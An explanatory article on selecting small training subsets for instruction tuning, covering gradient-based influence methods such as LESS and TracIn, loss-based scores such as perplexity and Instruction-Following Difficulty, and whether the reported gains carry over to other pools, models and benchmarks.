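# Selecting small training subsets for instruction tuning: influence-based and loss-based methods, and whether their gains generalise

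## Instruction tuning and the problem of choosing a subset

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents, instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and responses that carry them out. For example, the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" is paired with the response "Le chien court." Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used this example to describe the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and trained a model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the mixture. On types of task left out of the training, the tuned model beat GPT-3, a larger model without such tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

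Open collections of instruction-response pairs now contain millions of examples, which vary in quality and cover some kinds of content far more than others. Selection methods search such a collection, called the pool, for a small subset that trains a model at least as well as the whole pool does. Researchers disagree about how well these methods work, and especially about whether a gain measured in one setting carries over to others.

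### Loss, gradients and LoRA

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the response. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual loss is the average cross-entropy per token:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. At each position, the model is given the instruction and the correct response so far, and the formula uses the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. If each word of "Le chien court" is one token and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, about 0.61. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

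The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The simplest training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Influence-based selection relies on the fact that if two examples have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one tends to lower it on the other.

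A model with seven billion parameters has a gradient with seven billion entries, far too many to store for every example in a pool. LoRA, a tuning method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), shortens the gradient by training far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, only 65,536 remain to train. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues could train as little as 0.01% of the parameters.

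### The selection problem

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, put the task formally. Given a pool $D$ of $N$ examples and a budget of $B$, find the subset $S$ that solves

$$\min_{S \subseteq D} R(S) \quad \text{subject to } |S| = B, \qquad R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta_S; z)]$$

where $\theta_S$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $P$ is the distribution of examples in the task wanted. In words: of all subsets of size $B$, choose the one whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on the task.

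Nobody can compute this expectation, because it covers every example the task might produce. In practice, researchers estimate it with the average loss on a target set, which contains a few examples of the capability they want. Target sets can be very small; Nayak and colleagues used 81 examples for a broad reasoning benchmark and 8 for grade-school mathematics.

Even with the target set chosen, trying every possible subset is infeasible, because properly evaluating each one means training a model on it. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested its influence-based method by selecting 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, and the number of possible subsets of that size has more than 23,000 digits.

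Instead of searching over subsets, selection methods therefore give each example a score meant to reflect its value for training. They then build the subset from the scores, in the simplest case by taking the $B$ highest. This requires on the order of $N$ computations and a single training run at the end.

The shortcut of scoring each example separately ignores how an example's value depends on what else is in the subset. Xia and colleagues concede that their method would rate two copies of the same example equally highly, as though the second helped as much as the first. They also point out that a lower loss on the target set does not always bring higher accuracy on the task, especially when the model has to write long answers. Selecting examples by their scores can therefore produce a poor subset even when the scores estimate the loss accurately.

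The formal problem above describes targeted selection, which uses a target set to choose examples for a named capability. General-purpose selection aims at good instruction following overall and has no target set, so the score must come from the example itself and some model's behaviour on it. For instance, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, scored the pool by Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which compares the loss on a response with and without its instruction. They kept 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written pairs, and 10% of a second set, WizardLM. Unlike targeted selection, general-purpose selection has no obvious test to run afterwards. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) argue in *Chasing Random* that its usefulness therefore depends strongly on whether it works beyond the few set-ups its designers chose.

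### LIMA and the turn to automatic selection

Much of the interest in small subsets goes back to a dataset assembled by hand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, filtering for quality and style, and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared the answers of the tuned model, also called LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and rated LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 (April 2023 version) in 43% of cases.

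Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a thousand good examples could well be enough. Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers instead of 2,000 unfiltered ones raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while a sixteenfold increase in the number of filtered examples barely raised it.

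The grades came from ChatGPT, which affects how far the conclusion generalises. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on the LIMA data with models tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either mathematics problems or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific models did much better on those tasks. Yet when GPT-4o judged answers to the mathematics problems using LIMA's own grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers, many of which were wrong. Training on a thousand well-styled examples seems to improve a model's style, but whether it improves anything else depends on the test.

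Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the mental effort of constructing such examples is hard to scale up. LIMA left open how to find good examples in a large pool automatically, and Li and colleagues started from that question. There was already a hint that perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), the obvious measure, would be inadequate. As LIMA's training went on, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while the quality of its own answers improved, and Zhou and colleagues chose the final version of the model by hand.

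### Two meanings of "generalise"

The question whether the gains of selection generalise can mean two different things.

Off-target performance is performance on tasks that a subset was not chosen to improve. For example, training on a subset chosen for mathematics might also change how well a model translates or holds a general conversation. Early work on instruction tuning tested whether the method as a whole improves performance on types of task absent from training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and kept entire clusters out of training, so that a model tested on logical entailment between sentences had seen no entailment dataset. Their models of 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on the unseen tasks, but those of 8 billion and fewer got worse, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up all their capacity. Later, better-trained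 small models may not behave the same way, but improvement outside the training tasks should be measured rather than assumed.

The other meaning, transfer of the method, is that a selection method keeps its advantage when the pool, budget, base model or benchmark changes. This is hard to judge from the literature because each group tends to work in its own setting. Diddee and Ippolito found budgets ranging from 200 to 15,000 examples in earlier work. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, note that a typical study picks about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000, while the datasets behind widely used models contain from 300,000 to several million. The base model is often Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards.

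The answers can differ. For example, a method might transfer to every pool it is tried on, finding good mathematics examples each time, while each model trained on its selections loses some skill in translation. Another method might select an excellent all-round subset from one pool but fail on the next.

### What a fair comparison needs

A good model trained on a selected subset is evidence for the selection method only if the alternatives would have produced a worse model.

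Leaving the model untuned takes the least compute, and Nayak and colleagues complain that studies of targeted selection often omit this comparison. In their own experiments, Qwen3 4B, a small base model from 2025, scored higher on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU test described below) before tuning than after it. They suggest that the pool had nothing useful to add, or that the test questions had leaked into the model's pretraining data. When tuning lowers scores, a ranking of selection methods shows only which method lowered them least.

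Comparing a selected subset with a random one of the same size separates the effect of which examples are chosen from the effect of how many. Ivison and colleagues drew some random subsets uniformly from the whole pool and others evenly across its sources. Results from the two can differ a great deal when a few sources dominate the pool. With 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, training on the uniform draw gave a score of 18.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, while training on the balanced draw gave 33.2. A method that only evened out the sources would therefore look impressive if it were compared only with the uniform draw. Diddee and Ippolito added a stricter control, which they call strict random. They removed every example that any of the tested methods had selected and sampled from the rest. If that sample trains an equally good model, the methods' scores have not identified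 especially useful examples.

Comparing a selected subset with the full pool shows whether selection improves the model or only reduces the amount of training. A comparison with a random subset is also necessary, because a method can beat one baseline but not the other. In Xia and colleagues' results, Llama 2 7B scored 50.2 on MMLU when trained on the 5% of the pool that LESS selected and 46.5 when trained on a random 5%, but 51.6 when trained on the full pool.

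Results also depend on chance, including the draw of the random subset and the order of the training examples, so a single run is weak evidence. Over three random seeds, Xia and colleagues report standard deviations that are mostly below one point but reach 2.4 in one case, which is as large as some of the gains under discussion. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for the random baselines but reported single runs for the selection methods. This is understandable at that scale, but it means a one-point gap between two methods should not carry much weight.

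Eight benchmarks recur in this research:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Solve 27 kinds of reasoning problem, such as logical deduction and working out the order of events |
| TydiQA | Find the answer to a question in a given passage, in a range of very different languages |
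| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in mathematics that take several steps |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a given English passage |
| HumanEval | Write short programs that pass a set of tests (some papers list it as "Codex") |
| AlpacaEval | Answer 805 open-ended requests; a judge model compares the answers with those of a reference model |
| IFEval | Follow about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length |

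For several of these, the target set is the worked examples that also appear in the prompt at test time. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Nayak and colleagues used 16 as the target set and the other 148 for testing. They left MMLU and SQuAD out of their main experiments because scores there are "largely saturated", which makes differences between methods hard to see, and dropped AlpacaEval because the judge model would have cost too much across so many runs.

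## Scoring by influence: how LESS works

LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search), a method by Xia and colleagues, scores each example in the pool by its influence, an estimate of how much training on that example would lower the loss on the target set. The estimate is based on a calculation for a single training step, which needs several changes to work for a language model.

### The effect of one training step

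Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one training step on an example $z$ from the pool. The step changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$. For a small move, the change in a smooth function is roughly its gradient times the move (a first-order Taylor expansion), so the loss on a target example $z'$ changes by

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}; z') - \ell(\theta; z') \approx \nabla \ell(\theta; z') \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta) = -\eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta; z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$$

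The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ if the inner product is positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if the inner product is negative.

In a model with two parameters, suppose the target example has the gradient (3, 4), candidate A has (6, 0) and candidate B has (0.6, 0.8). The inner product with the target is 3 × 6 + 4 × 0 = 18 for A and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for B. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A should lower the target loss by about 0.18 and a step on B by about 0.05, so A is the better choice on this measure.

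The approximation treats the gradient as constant during the step, and its error grows with the square of the step's size. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested it on a network of 240,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for a small network, but a language model is tens of thousands of times larger, and the evidence for models that size is less direct.

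### Adding up a whole training run

Pruthi and colleagues extended the idea from one step to a full training run. In their method, TracIn, the influence of a training example is the total fall in the loss on $z'$ over all the steps that used the example. If each step uses a single example, every change in the target loss belongs to exactly one of them, so the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in loss between the start and the end of training. Putting in the one-step approximation gives

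$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)$$

where $z_t$ is the example used at step $t$.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of one example per step and plain gradient descent unrealistic. Using batches doesn't change the ranking of examples, because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. Each of $b$ examples therefore receives $1/b$ of the credit, which divides every score by the same number. The choice of optimiser is harder to account for, and LESS handles it separately.

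Following every step would also mean replaying the entire training run. Pruthi and colleagues therefore compute gradients only at a few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and add up the inner products, each multiplied by the learning rate at that checkpoint.

They used TracIn mainly to find mistakes in training data. An example with a wrong label tends to have a strong influence on its own loss, because little else in the data teaches the model to give that answer. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used TracIn to rank the examples by this influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Two older methods found fewer than half of them in their top fifth.

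Selection has to judge examples before the model trains on them, whereas finding mistakes involves examples it has already seen. Pruthi and colleagues explain that the checkpoint formula also estimates what would have happened if the model had trained on an example at each checkpoint, so it can score examples that were not used in the run.

### The difference from influence functions

"Influence" has an older meaning in statistics, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to machine learning. They asked how the loss on a test example would change if a training example had been absent and the model had been retrained without it. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of giving the example slightly more weight:

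$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the vector of parameters at the end of training. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around $\hat\theta$. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would again be the inner product of the two gradients, but with a minus sign.

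The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If the other examples hardly constrain the parameters in some direction, a single example can push the model a long way in that direction, and the formula gives it more influence. But for a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 49 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang found ways to avoid writing it out, but their derivation still assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Pruthi and colleagues object that modern networks rarely train to anything like that precision, and their method, TracIn, needs neither assumption.

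Leaving out the Hessian can distort influence estimates. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful. This is partly due to the set-up, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a positive inner product. The result still shows that a training example can resemble the target without helping the model predict it.

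The two approaches also treat duplicates differently. If a training set contains the same example twice, removing one copy barely changes the retrained model, so neither copy looks important under the removal test, whereas TracIn gives each copy full credit.

### Warmup and the Adam update

TracIn's formula needs checkpoints from a training run, but the run of interest can't happen until the subset has been selected. Xia and colleagues therefore start with a warmup, training the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data) and saving a checkpoint after each. They compute all gradients at those four checkpoints.

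The warmup accounts for much of the method's success. Llama 2 7B averaged 49.3 on MMLU, TydiQA and BBH when trained on subsets that LESS selected after a warmup, but 46.2 when the gradients came from the untuned model, barely above the 46.0 for random selection. The comparison is not entirely clean, because an untuned model supplies only one set of parameters and no optimiser history, but a single checkpoint from the warmup run was enough for an average of 47.8. Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a great deal at the start of instruction tuning and less afterwards. The results of longer warmups fit that account, since using 25% of the pool raised the average only to 49.9, and using all of it to 50.5.

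*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) supports the idea that gradients settle down. When fresh target gradients were combined with saved pool gradients, the ranking of the pool barely changed over the 40 training steps after a warmup, with rank correlations between 0.952 and 0.991. But the top 10% still missed between 10% and 22% of the examples that a full recomputation would have selected. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) skipped the warmup and used only the gradients of the untuned model's output layer. Their subsets gave scores that differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average. A warmup may therefore matter more for some kinds of gradient than for others.

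Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step separately for each parameter. Plain gradient descent is a poor substitute. On a random quarter of the pool, it gave Llama 2 7B an average score of 44.0, against 46.9 with Adam. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Writing $g$ for the current example's gradient, its update is

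$$\Gamma = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat m = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

with every operation applied entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change, the denominators correct for their starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root of $v$ shrinks the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually large.

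The Taylor expansion multiplies the target gradient by the change in the parameters, whatever optimiser produces that change. LESS therefore keeps the plain gradient for the target example but replaces the training example's gradient with $\Gamma$. The running averages in $\Gamma$ come from the warmup.

This correction improved the average score only slightly. When Xia and colleagues warmed up on the full pool, selection with the Adam update averaged 50.5, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients. On TydiQA, plain gradients did slightly better. A cruder approximation of Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, averaged 47.8.

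### Why LESS uses cosine similarity

The inner product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions. An example's loss is averaged over the tokens of its response, so its gradient is too. The gradients of different tokens point in different directions, and they seem to cancel out more in long responses. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses had smaller gradients in every source they examined. The inner product therefore favours short responses just because they are short.

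LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions. In the example above, the target gradient (3, 4) has length 5, candidate A has length 6 and candidate B has length 1. The cosine is 18 / (5 × 6) = 0.6 for A and 5 / (5 × 1) = 1.0 for B, so B now ranks first. B points in the same direction as the target and ranked lower under the inner product only because its gradient was small. A long explanation might likewise have a smaller gradient than a one-word answer.

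With Llama 2 7B and 5% of the pool, the two measures gave the following scores. The average number of response tokens per selected example is in brackets.

| Task | Random | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

With the inner product, LESS did worse than random selection on two of the three tasks. Cosine similarity fixed that, though the subsets for MMLU and TydiQA still contained mostly short responses. This preference for short responses is partly appropriate, since an MMLU answer is a single letter. But Nayak and colleagues found that LESS selected shorter examples than two rival methods did on all five of their tasks, including mathematics and programming, so some bias toward short examples probably remains.

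The change weakens the theoretical basis for the score, because a cosine does not estimate the fall in target loss. Under plain gradient descent, a step on candidate A would lower that loss more than a step on B. The argument for using the cosine is that it gives better subsets. Xia and colleagues think the underlying problem is that selection treats a response as a unit when some of its tokens help and others do not. Scoring tokens separately would address this, but they thought it would take too much computation.

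### Shrinking the gradients and combining the scores

Even with LoRA, the gradients are large. Xia and colleagues trained 135 million LoRA parameters in Llama 2 7B, just under 2% of the model. Storing a gradient of that length at four checkpoints for each of 270,000 examples would take roughly 290 terabytes at two bytes per number.

A random projection shortens each gradient to 8,192 numbers. To compute each number, LESS gives every entry of the gradient a random plus or minus sign and sums the results, using the same signs for every example. This approximately preserves inner products because, when two projected vectors are multiplied, the terms that pair matching entries reinforce one another, while those that pair unrelated entries have random signs and mostly cancel. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) makes this precise. With 8,192 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.01.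 The projected gradients take up 17.7 gigabytes in total and can be reused for a new target task.

Shorter projections reduced the benefit. In single runs with a warmup on the full pool, the average score was 48.4 with 1,024 dimensions and 49.7 with 8,192. On BBH, the shorter projection scored only 0.4 points higher than random selection.

It remains to turn similarities with many target examples into one score. Benchmarks such as MMLU consist of subtasks, in this case 57 subjects with five target examples each. LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask, compares every candidate with each average, and keeps the candidate's best result:

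$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\!\left(\bar g_{j,i},\, \tilde\Gamma_i(z)\right)$$

Here, $\bar g_{j,i}$ is the average projected gradient of subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, $\tilde\Gamma_i(z)$ is the candidate's projected Adam update at that checkpoint, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in the corresponding epoch. LESS selects the highest-scoring 5% of the pool as the training subset.

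Taking the maximum lets a candidate that is very useful for law and useless for everything else beat one that is mildly useful for all 57 subjects. It also doesn't guarantee each subject a share of the subset. Nayak and colleagues found that selecting the candidates with the highest maximum similarity did worse on three of their five tasks than other ways of selecting from the same similarities, possibly because the chosen examples cluster around a few of the target examples.

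### The 2024 experiments

Xia and colleagues built their pool from four sources. Flan V2 and CoT (100,000 examples each) are older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, and CoT adds written-out reasoning. Dolly (15,011 examples) and Open Assistant 1 (55,668) contain open-ended requests with answers written by people. None of the four obviously overlaps with the target tasks. The base models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

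| Task | Base model | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| TydiQA | Llama 2 7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| TydiQA | Llama 2 13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| TydiQA | Mistral 7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
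| BBH | Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| BBH | Llama 2 13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| BBH | Mistral 7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine pairs of model and task. Xia and colleagues summarise the advantage as 2 to 5 points, but their table shows gains of 0.6 to 3.7, with an average of about 2.5.

The better-known claim is that 5% of the data can outperform all of it. It did in five of the nine pairs, but the evidence varies in strength. For Llama 2 13B on TydiQA, the margin was 0.3 points, no larger than the variation between runs. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, the LESS subset beat the full pool by 1.4 points, but the untuned model beat both, so selection only reduced the harm from tuning. The evidence is stronger for Mistral 7B on BBH, where tuning on the full pool lowered the score and tuning on the selected 5% raised it. Xia and colleagues suggest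 that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a given task.

Selection helps less when the pool already contains many relevant examples. On GSM8K, LESS scored 21.0 and random selection 17.0, but training on the full pool scored 30.5. The CoT source contains many problems similar to those in GSM8K, and removing 95% of the pool discarded most of them.

On Llama 2 7B, LESS also beat three methods that take less compute to find examples similar to the target. The best of these was BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, which trailed LESS by 1.7 to 3.5 points. RDS, which compares the model's internal state at the last token of each example, did worse than random selection on all three tasks. This is only weak evidence against using internal states in general, because they can be read in places other than the last token. Training Llama 2 7B directly on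 the target set gave a BBH score of 36.5, lower than the untuned model's.

### Scores from another model

The model that scores the pool can differ from the model trained on the subset. Researchers call the scoring model a proxy model when it is smaller or needs less compute. Xia and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to select data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and the selected subsets beat random ones in all six cases.

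In three of the six cases, the smaller model's subsets also beat those selected with the trained model's own gradients. On TydiQA, Llama 2 13B scored 57.5 with the smaller model's choices and 54.6 with its own. Being able to select data with a smaller model is convenient, but this result doesn't fit the theory well. If LESS accurately measured an example's influence on a particular model, that model's own gradients should do at least as well as a smaller model's. The scores seem to capture something more general about which examples suit a task.

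Many different sets of examples can push a model in a similar direction, which may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses output-layer gradients, ranked individual examples differently from LESS. But the combined gradients of the two methods' subsets had a cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for the subsets chosen by LESS and a method based on hidden states.

Influence scores computed with one model are not always useful for selecting another model's training data. Xia and colleagues tested this in single runs on TydiQA, using models from the Pythia family to select the data. The smallest has 14 million parameters and cannot do the task at all. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 17.7 when trained on data selected with this model, compared with 14.9 for random data. But it scored 17.4 without any tuning, and 32.6 with data selected using a 1-billion-parameter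 Pythia. Llama 2 7B, which is outside the Pythia family, did worse with the smallest model's selection than with random data, scoring 48.7 compared with 52.7.

Size alone does not explain the failure. Nayak and colleagues used two versions of SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model, to select data for Llama 2 7B, and matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. A 160-million-parameter Pythia model often did no better than random selection. Nayak and colleagues could not say what makes a good proxy.

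### A Bengali question and an English answer

Xia and colleagues also looked at which examples their method retrieved. One target example from TydiQA has a Bengali passage about the history of Bengal, a question about when the region was divided, and the answer 1905. BM25 retrieved a Bengali exercise in filling in a missing word in a sentence about cricket. RDS retrieved a Bengali task on classifying hateful posts. The top choice of LESS was in English and had a passage about quantum computers, a question about the year they were shown to be possible, and the answer 1998.

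The two methods that need less compute matched the language, while LESS matched the task, finding an answer in a passage. That makes sense for a gradient-based method, since a gradient reflects what the model would have to change to produce the response. However, one well-chosen example proves little, and the two answers are also superficially similar because both are years.

LESS took mostly Flan V2 examples for MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions. It strongly favoured Dolly for TydiQA, where many Dolly examples ask about a given passage, and took mainly CoT, whose answers include reasoning, for BBH. These choices are sensible, though they could reflect answer format as much as the skill involved. Xia and colleagues could find no pattern in the lowest-scoring examples.

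### From lower loss to better answers

The case for LESS rests on two assumptions. Training on examples with high scores should lower the loss on the target set, and a lower loss should mean better performance on the task.

Nayak and colleagues tested both by sorting a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten bands by similarity to the target, then training Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. When they measured similarity with LESS, the loss on the target set rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. When they used hidden states or an off-the-shelf text encoder instead, it did not rise reliably. The result held for other models and for a second pool. Zhang and colleagues found nearly as strong a relationship with their output-layer gradients. The score therefore still predicts loss on the target set, despite the approximations used to compute it.

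The link from loss to performance is weaker. Among models trained on the nearest band, those whose data was selected with the text encoder outperformed those that used LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target set. Nayak and colleagues also divided the nearest band into ten finer ones. With LESS, loss still rose with distance across these bands, but task performance hardly differed. It seems that gradients can be used to separate useful examples from useless ones, but not good examples from very good ones.

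The subset that gives the lowest loss might not give the best benchmark performance, for at least two reasons. First, the loss averages over all the tokens in a response, whereas a benchmark often checks only the final answer. In a 100-token solution to a mathematics problem, the one number that decides whether the answer is right may contribute a hundredth of the loss. Second, the loss in these tests is measured on the target set, which for GSM8K is eight problems. A subset can suit those eight well without suiting the 1,319 problems in the test.

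Xia and colleagues note that their derivation works for any differentiable objective, so another such objective could replace the loss. Accuracy is not differentiable, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) proposes using policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that estimates how changing the parameters would affect a reward such as accuracy.

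### Duplicates and near-duplicates

LESS gives a second copy of an example the same score as the first. In training, though, a model that has learned from one copy usually has a smaller gradient on the other, so it learns less from the second copy. Exact duplicates are easy to remove beforehand. Examples that differ in wording but push the model in the same direction are a more serious problem, because if one of them has a high score, the others do too.

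In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, choosing the examples with the highest influence scores for GSM8K filled the subset from a single source, and the resulting model scored 13 points below a baseline trained on randomly selected data. A variant that limited the share of the subset from any one source or length range scored 12 points above that baseline.

Other methods account for interactions between examples in the score. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes GREATS, which selects examples during training and lowers a candidate's score if its gradient resembles those of examples already chosen. The method in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves the choice of data step by step, using gradients computed through the training process. It selected better subsets than LESS for both MMLU and BBH from the same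 four sources that Xia and colleagues used, with a 1.5-point gain over the best alternative on BBH.

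## Scoring by loss: perplexity and Instruction-Following Difficulty

Methods like LESS need a target set, so they cannot be used for general-purpose selection. The easiest score to obtain instead is each example's loss, which a language model can compute in one forward pass without gradients.

### Selecting by perplexity

Ranking a pool by perplexity gives the same order as ranking it by average loss. Which part of the ranking to keep is less obvious. High-perplexity examples may contain what the model has yet to learn, but they may also be garbled or eccentric. Low-perplexity examples are predictable, so the model may have little to learn from them.

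Researchers disagree about which perplexity range to select. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) takes examples from the 30th to 60th percentiles of perplexity as a baseline. *Data Whisperer* (2025), which selects data for single tasks by a method other than perplexity, reports that its 1% subsets had lower perplexity than the full datasets on all three tasks examined. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adapts perplexity-based selection to the task and the budget.

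Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, tested all three bands in four domains. From 10,000 examples per domain, they selected the 10% with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity (20% for code). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the mathematics data and Llama 3 8B on the rest. The average scores were:

| Domain | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Random | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.0 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
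| General requests | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Medicine | 49.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| Code | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 43.0 |

Low perplexity worked best for mathematics and the middle band worked best for code, while the low and high bands did about equally well in the other two domains. Each band did worse than random selection in at least one domain.

An earlier result was much worse for perplexity. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 5% of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. Their winning score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses. Random selection scored 0.936. Selection by perplexity scored 0.261, which means that its losses outnumbered its wins by 74% of the prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the results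 of Su and colleagues, whose general requests also came from Alpaca, though the two experiments used different base models, pool sizes and tests.

Raw loss is an ambiguous signal because a response can be hard to predict for several reasons. If an instruction asks for a poem about the sea, any particular poem will have a high loss, even for a model that writes good poems. The answer to a sum the model cannot do will also have a high loss, but only this loss indicates a missing skill. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*. Many instructions have several valid answers, but the dataset contains just one, so a high loss may reflect that answer's format, tone or style of reasoning.

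### How IFD works

Li and colleagues designed Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) to separate the difficulty of following an instruction from the difficulty of predicting the response as a piece of text. They argue that raw loss was a reasonable measure when models had to learn both knowledge and instruction following during tuning. Current models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, so a useful score should isolate what the instruction contributes. IFD does this by dividing the loss on the response given its instruction by the loss on the response alone:

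$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

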